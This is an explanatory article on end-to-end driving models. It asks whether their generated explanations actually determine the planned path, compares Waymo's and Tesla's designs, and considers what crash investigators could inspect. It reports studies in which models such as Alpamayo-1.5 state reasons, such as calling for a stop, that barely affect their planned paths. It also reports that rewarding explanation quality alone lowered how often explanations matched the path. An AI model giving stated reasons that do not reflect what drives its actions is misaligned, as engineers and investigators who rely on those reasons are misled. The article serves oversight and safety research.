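To train it, Nvidia attached explanations, most of them written by language models, to 700,000 video segments. Human annotators watched two seconds of video and listed what might matter, then watched six more to see what the driver did. This order was meant to keep hindsight out of the explanations. Crossing intention reappears in this data as text. One category of scene covers people who seem to intend to cross but wait, because the car has priority or they choose to let it pass. In another, the driver yields to a pedestrian or cyclist, and the explained moment falls half a second before the driver brakes or steers away. A model can therefore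 learn to explain the recording driver's reaction, as the crossing predictors did.

Generating explanations improved the model's predicted paths. On difficult scenes, the closest of six paths was on average 0.87 metres from the human driver's, compared with 0.99 metres for a version that output only paths. In 75 simulated scenes, the share in which the car left the road fell from 17 to 11 per cent. Close encounters with others fell from 4 to 3 per cent, but this is within the margin of error, and the simulated traffic repeated its recorded movements instead of reacting to the car. Generating the text takes 70 of the model's 99 milliseconds, so a car at 30 mph travels 1.3 metres before it has a new plan, compared with 0.4 metres if the model skipped the text.

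### Whether the stated reasons drive the path

When a driving model outputs a sentence such as "slowing for the pedestrian", a safety engineer can use it as a forecast only if the planned path depends on it. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, notes that some models generate the text and the path from the same images without making the path depend on the text. In those models, the text can be a plausible explanation for a path that the network chose in some other way.

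Nvidia ran into a version of this problem in training. When it rewarded the model only for better explanations, their grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the share of explanations that matched the path fell from 62 to 53 per cent. Adding a reward for matching raised the share to 85 per cent. However, the explanation and the path could match even if the model produced each separately from the images.

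To test whether the path depends on the text, researchers have to change the text and see whether the path changes. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on four models. The researchers reversed an explanation's meaning, for instance from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and subtracted the effect of merely rewording it. For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras. In Alpamayo-1.5, a later version with extra trial-and-error training, changing the meaning moved the path 14 to 19 per cent as far as blanking out the cameras did. Two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, reacted more when the researchers deleted the text or replaced it with dots than when they changed its meaning.

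*CausalDriveBench* (2026) goes further and calls the reasoning "ornamental". In the same scene, explanations calling for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration produced nearly identical paths, as long as the model had either camera images or data on the car's recent motion. The paper found no measurable effect of the text in Alpamayo-1.5, where Manalu and colleagues found a modest one. The two studies used different methods, but both found that the text had much less influence than the cameras.

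Manalu and colleagues also compared unedited explanations with the accompanying paths. When Alpamayo-1.5 announced a move to the left or right, its path ended on that side in 71 of 155 scenes, slightly worse than a coin toss. This probably understates the agreement, because a car that moves left round a parked truck and then returns to its lane does not end up on the left. AutoVLA's path went the stated way in 187 of 202 scenes. Its typical left and right paths ended seven metres apart, so many were probably full turns. The driving instructions it receives could have determined both the explanation and the path.

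The clearest danger is a failure to brake. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) placed a stationary obstacle in Alpamayo-1.5's lane in simulation, and 58 per cent of the planned paths ran into it. The model's internal state did represent the obstacle, since a simple decoder could tell from it almost without error whether one was there. When the model drove through 24 reconstructed scenes, replanning as it went, adding a stopped car raised the share with a frontal collision from about one in four to about four in five. Stopping would have required braking at no more than 1.4 m/s², less than half the rate assumed for a controlled stop in earlier sections.

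In another test, the researchers turned a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane. The share of explanations that called for a stop rose from 10 to 99 per cent, but the distance the car planned to travel changed by only 0.41 metres. That distance depended mostly on the car's own recent speed, a shortcut that earlier planners also relied on with nuScenes.

Ordinary recordings would not have revealed the fault. On Nvidia's own road data, the planned paths entered a stationary object's space in only 2.5 per cent of cases, because most of the objects were parked at the kerb and the car had no need to brake. The obstacles in these tests either stood still or came to a stop. If a model brakes too late for something it has already registered, there is little reason to trust its response to a person who might step out.

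### What the companies say they run

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the most detail. It describes a foundation model with two parts that feed a common decoder. The fast part combines camera, lidar and radar data into objects and learned features. The slower part, trained with Gemini, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle on an otherwise clear road. The decoder predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's own path. Engineers train the whole model together, but it still represents objects and road elements explicitly, and a separate validation layer uses these to check each path. A smaller version with the same structure runs in the car.

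Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that the validation layer checks paths against physical limits and traffic law and blocks those that risk a collision. In the same piece, Waymo says it does not let a language model steer because such models are too slow for real-time control and have too little spatial awareness.

By this account, Waymo still makes explicit forecasts. Neither document makes clear whether the car's path depends on them or whether the same decoder just produces both, and neither reports how often the validation layer steps in. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the forecasts affect how the car drives.

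Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety requirements at its scale. Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends also favour Waymo, which has the longest record of driverless miles.

Axios describes Tesla, Wayve and the Canadian company Waabi as developing networks that go from raw sensor data to steering commands. Such networks could still make forecasts internally or produce side outputs that engineers can inspect, and UniAD also counts as end-to-end. Understanding AI argues that people exaggerate the contrast between Tesla and Waymo. The best evidence about Zoox is the 2025 recall filing described earlier, which attributed the problem to a wrong prediction. Zoox's software must have produced an explicit forecast then, but the filing does not show how the software has changed since.

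### Arguments for dropping the forecast and for keeping it

The main argument for dropping separate prediction is that too little information passes between modules. The images of the woman at the kerb may show her glance, her raised foot and the friend she is talking to. A box, a track and the label "pedestrian" contain none of this. Hu and colleagues add that errors accumulate from one module to the next when engineers train each for its own goal. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) notes that separate prediction also becomes harder with every additional agent. Waymo abandoned its many specialised models because they became impossible to maintain.

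UniAD is a partial answer to this argument. It widens the connection between modules and still produces a forecast that people can look at.

A second argument for end-to-end models is that a single network can learn interaction, for example that edging forward makes others brake. But it can learn this only if it practises in a setting where others react, and the behaviour of simulated road users is itself a forecast of how real ones would behave. Removing the forecast from the car may therefore only move it into the training.

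The argument for keeping a forecast is that it can be checked and overridden. Engineers can compare each forecast with what the person did a few seconds later, on every mile and without waiting for a crash. They can also measure its calibration, or test how well it works for people in wheelchairs or at night. If a network outputs only a path, they can check only the path, which is usually fine even when the network has misread somebody, because most people on the pavement stay there.

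An explicit estimate also gives other software something to act on. *Lao Siji* (2026) describes an end-to-end version of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, that was trained in closed-loop simulation and has a limit outside the network tied to the car ahead. Removing that limit raised the number of scenes with an at-fault frontal collision from 15 to 76. The training gave the network no target for braking, so a better method might make the limit unnecessary.

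Cercola and colleagues repaired Alpamayo-1.5 in a similar way, without retraining it. While the network was generating a path, they added a penalty for entering the obstacle's space, much as UniAD does with occupancy. In 24 scenes where the car had to brake for a vehicle that stopped ahead, it hit the vehicle in 13 without the penalty and in none with it. This version used the obstacle's exact position, which a real car would have to estimate. They also tried estimating the position from the network's internal state, and tested this at places they had not used for fitting. The share of paths that ran into an obstacle fell from 65 to 12 per cent with estimated positions, compared with 6 per cent using exact positions.

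Critics of explicit forecasts can reply that a forecast gives false assurance if the planner doesn't use it. *MAP* shows that this can happen, since switching off the modules barely mattered. The objection applies to forecasts that only accompany the path, and is weaker against a separate check that can block the path, as Waymo's is meant to. But a check for future collisions also has to forecast where others will be, and that forecast can be wrong too.

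### What investigators could read after a crash

In the Tempe investigation, the NTSB could follow the software's labels and forecasts almost from one tenth of a second to the next. With a network that outputs only a path, the record would contain the sensor data, the car's speed and the planned path at each moment. Investigators could see that the planned path continued ahead, but not whether the network had failed to detect the pedestrian, predicted that she would wait, or detected her but failed to respond.

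Investigators would have other sources, but none would be a full substitute. If the model generates text, they could read it, but the Alpamayo results show that it could badly mislead them. The log might include an instruction to stop even though the planned path hardly slowed the car. They could also train a decoder on the network's internal state, as Cercola and colleagues did. A decoder can show whether the network had information about the pedestrian, which would distinguish a failure to detect the pedestrian from a failure to respond, but it can't show whether the network used that information.

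The most informative method is to run the network again on the recorded data with one thing changed. Investigators could erase the pedestrian from the images, as Manalu and colleagues erased objects, or alter the car's recorded speed. If the planned path stayed the same without the pedestrian, she had not influenced it. Investigators would need the exact version of the network, its complete inputs and many runs, because models such as Alpamayo start each path from random numbers. In practice they would depend on the manufacturer, as the NTSB depended on Uber to re-run the Tempe crash.

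This is a practical question for Tesla's robotaxis, which use cameras and an end-to-end network. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA opened a file, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), to decide whether to grant a petition for an investigation. The file covers an estimated 1,000 Model Y and Cybercab robotaxis. The petitioner alleges that they exceed the speed limit in active school zones and supplied three links to video. NHTSA lists four reports, none involving a crash or an injury, and has made no finding.

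NHTSA opened an earlier file, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), on 3 September. It is an audit of how Tesla certified that the Cybercab meets federal safety standards although it has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, and it does not examine how the car drives. ABC News' *Feds launch probe into Tesla's deployment of Cybercab vehicles* (2026) reported that Tesla was deploying about 1,000 Cybercabs. According to NHTSA, service began with a small number, and 1,000 is its estimate of how many vehicles the audit covers.

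Investigators could settle the speeding allegation without access to the network, using the car's speed, its position and the hours of the school zone. A collision with a child in such a zone would be harder to investigate. NHTSA is already asking whether Waymo's car in Santa Monica was cautious enough for a street where children might run out. To examine the same question for a path-only network, investigators could replay the approach with the school sign, the parked cars and the visible children removed one at a time. If the planned speed never changed, the network had not adjusted the speed for any of them. If it did change, investigators would know what the network had responded to, but not whether it had predicted that a child would run out.
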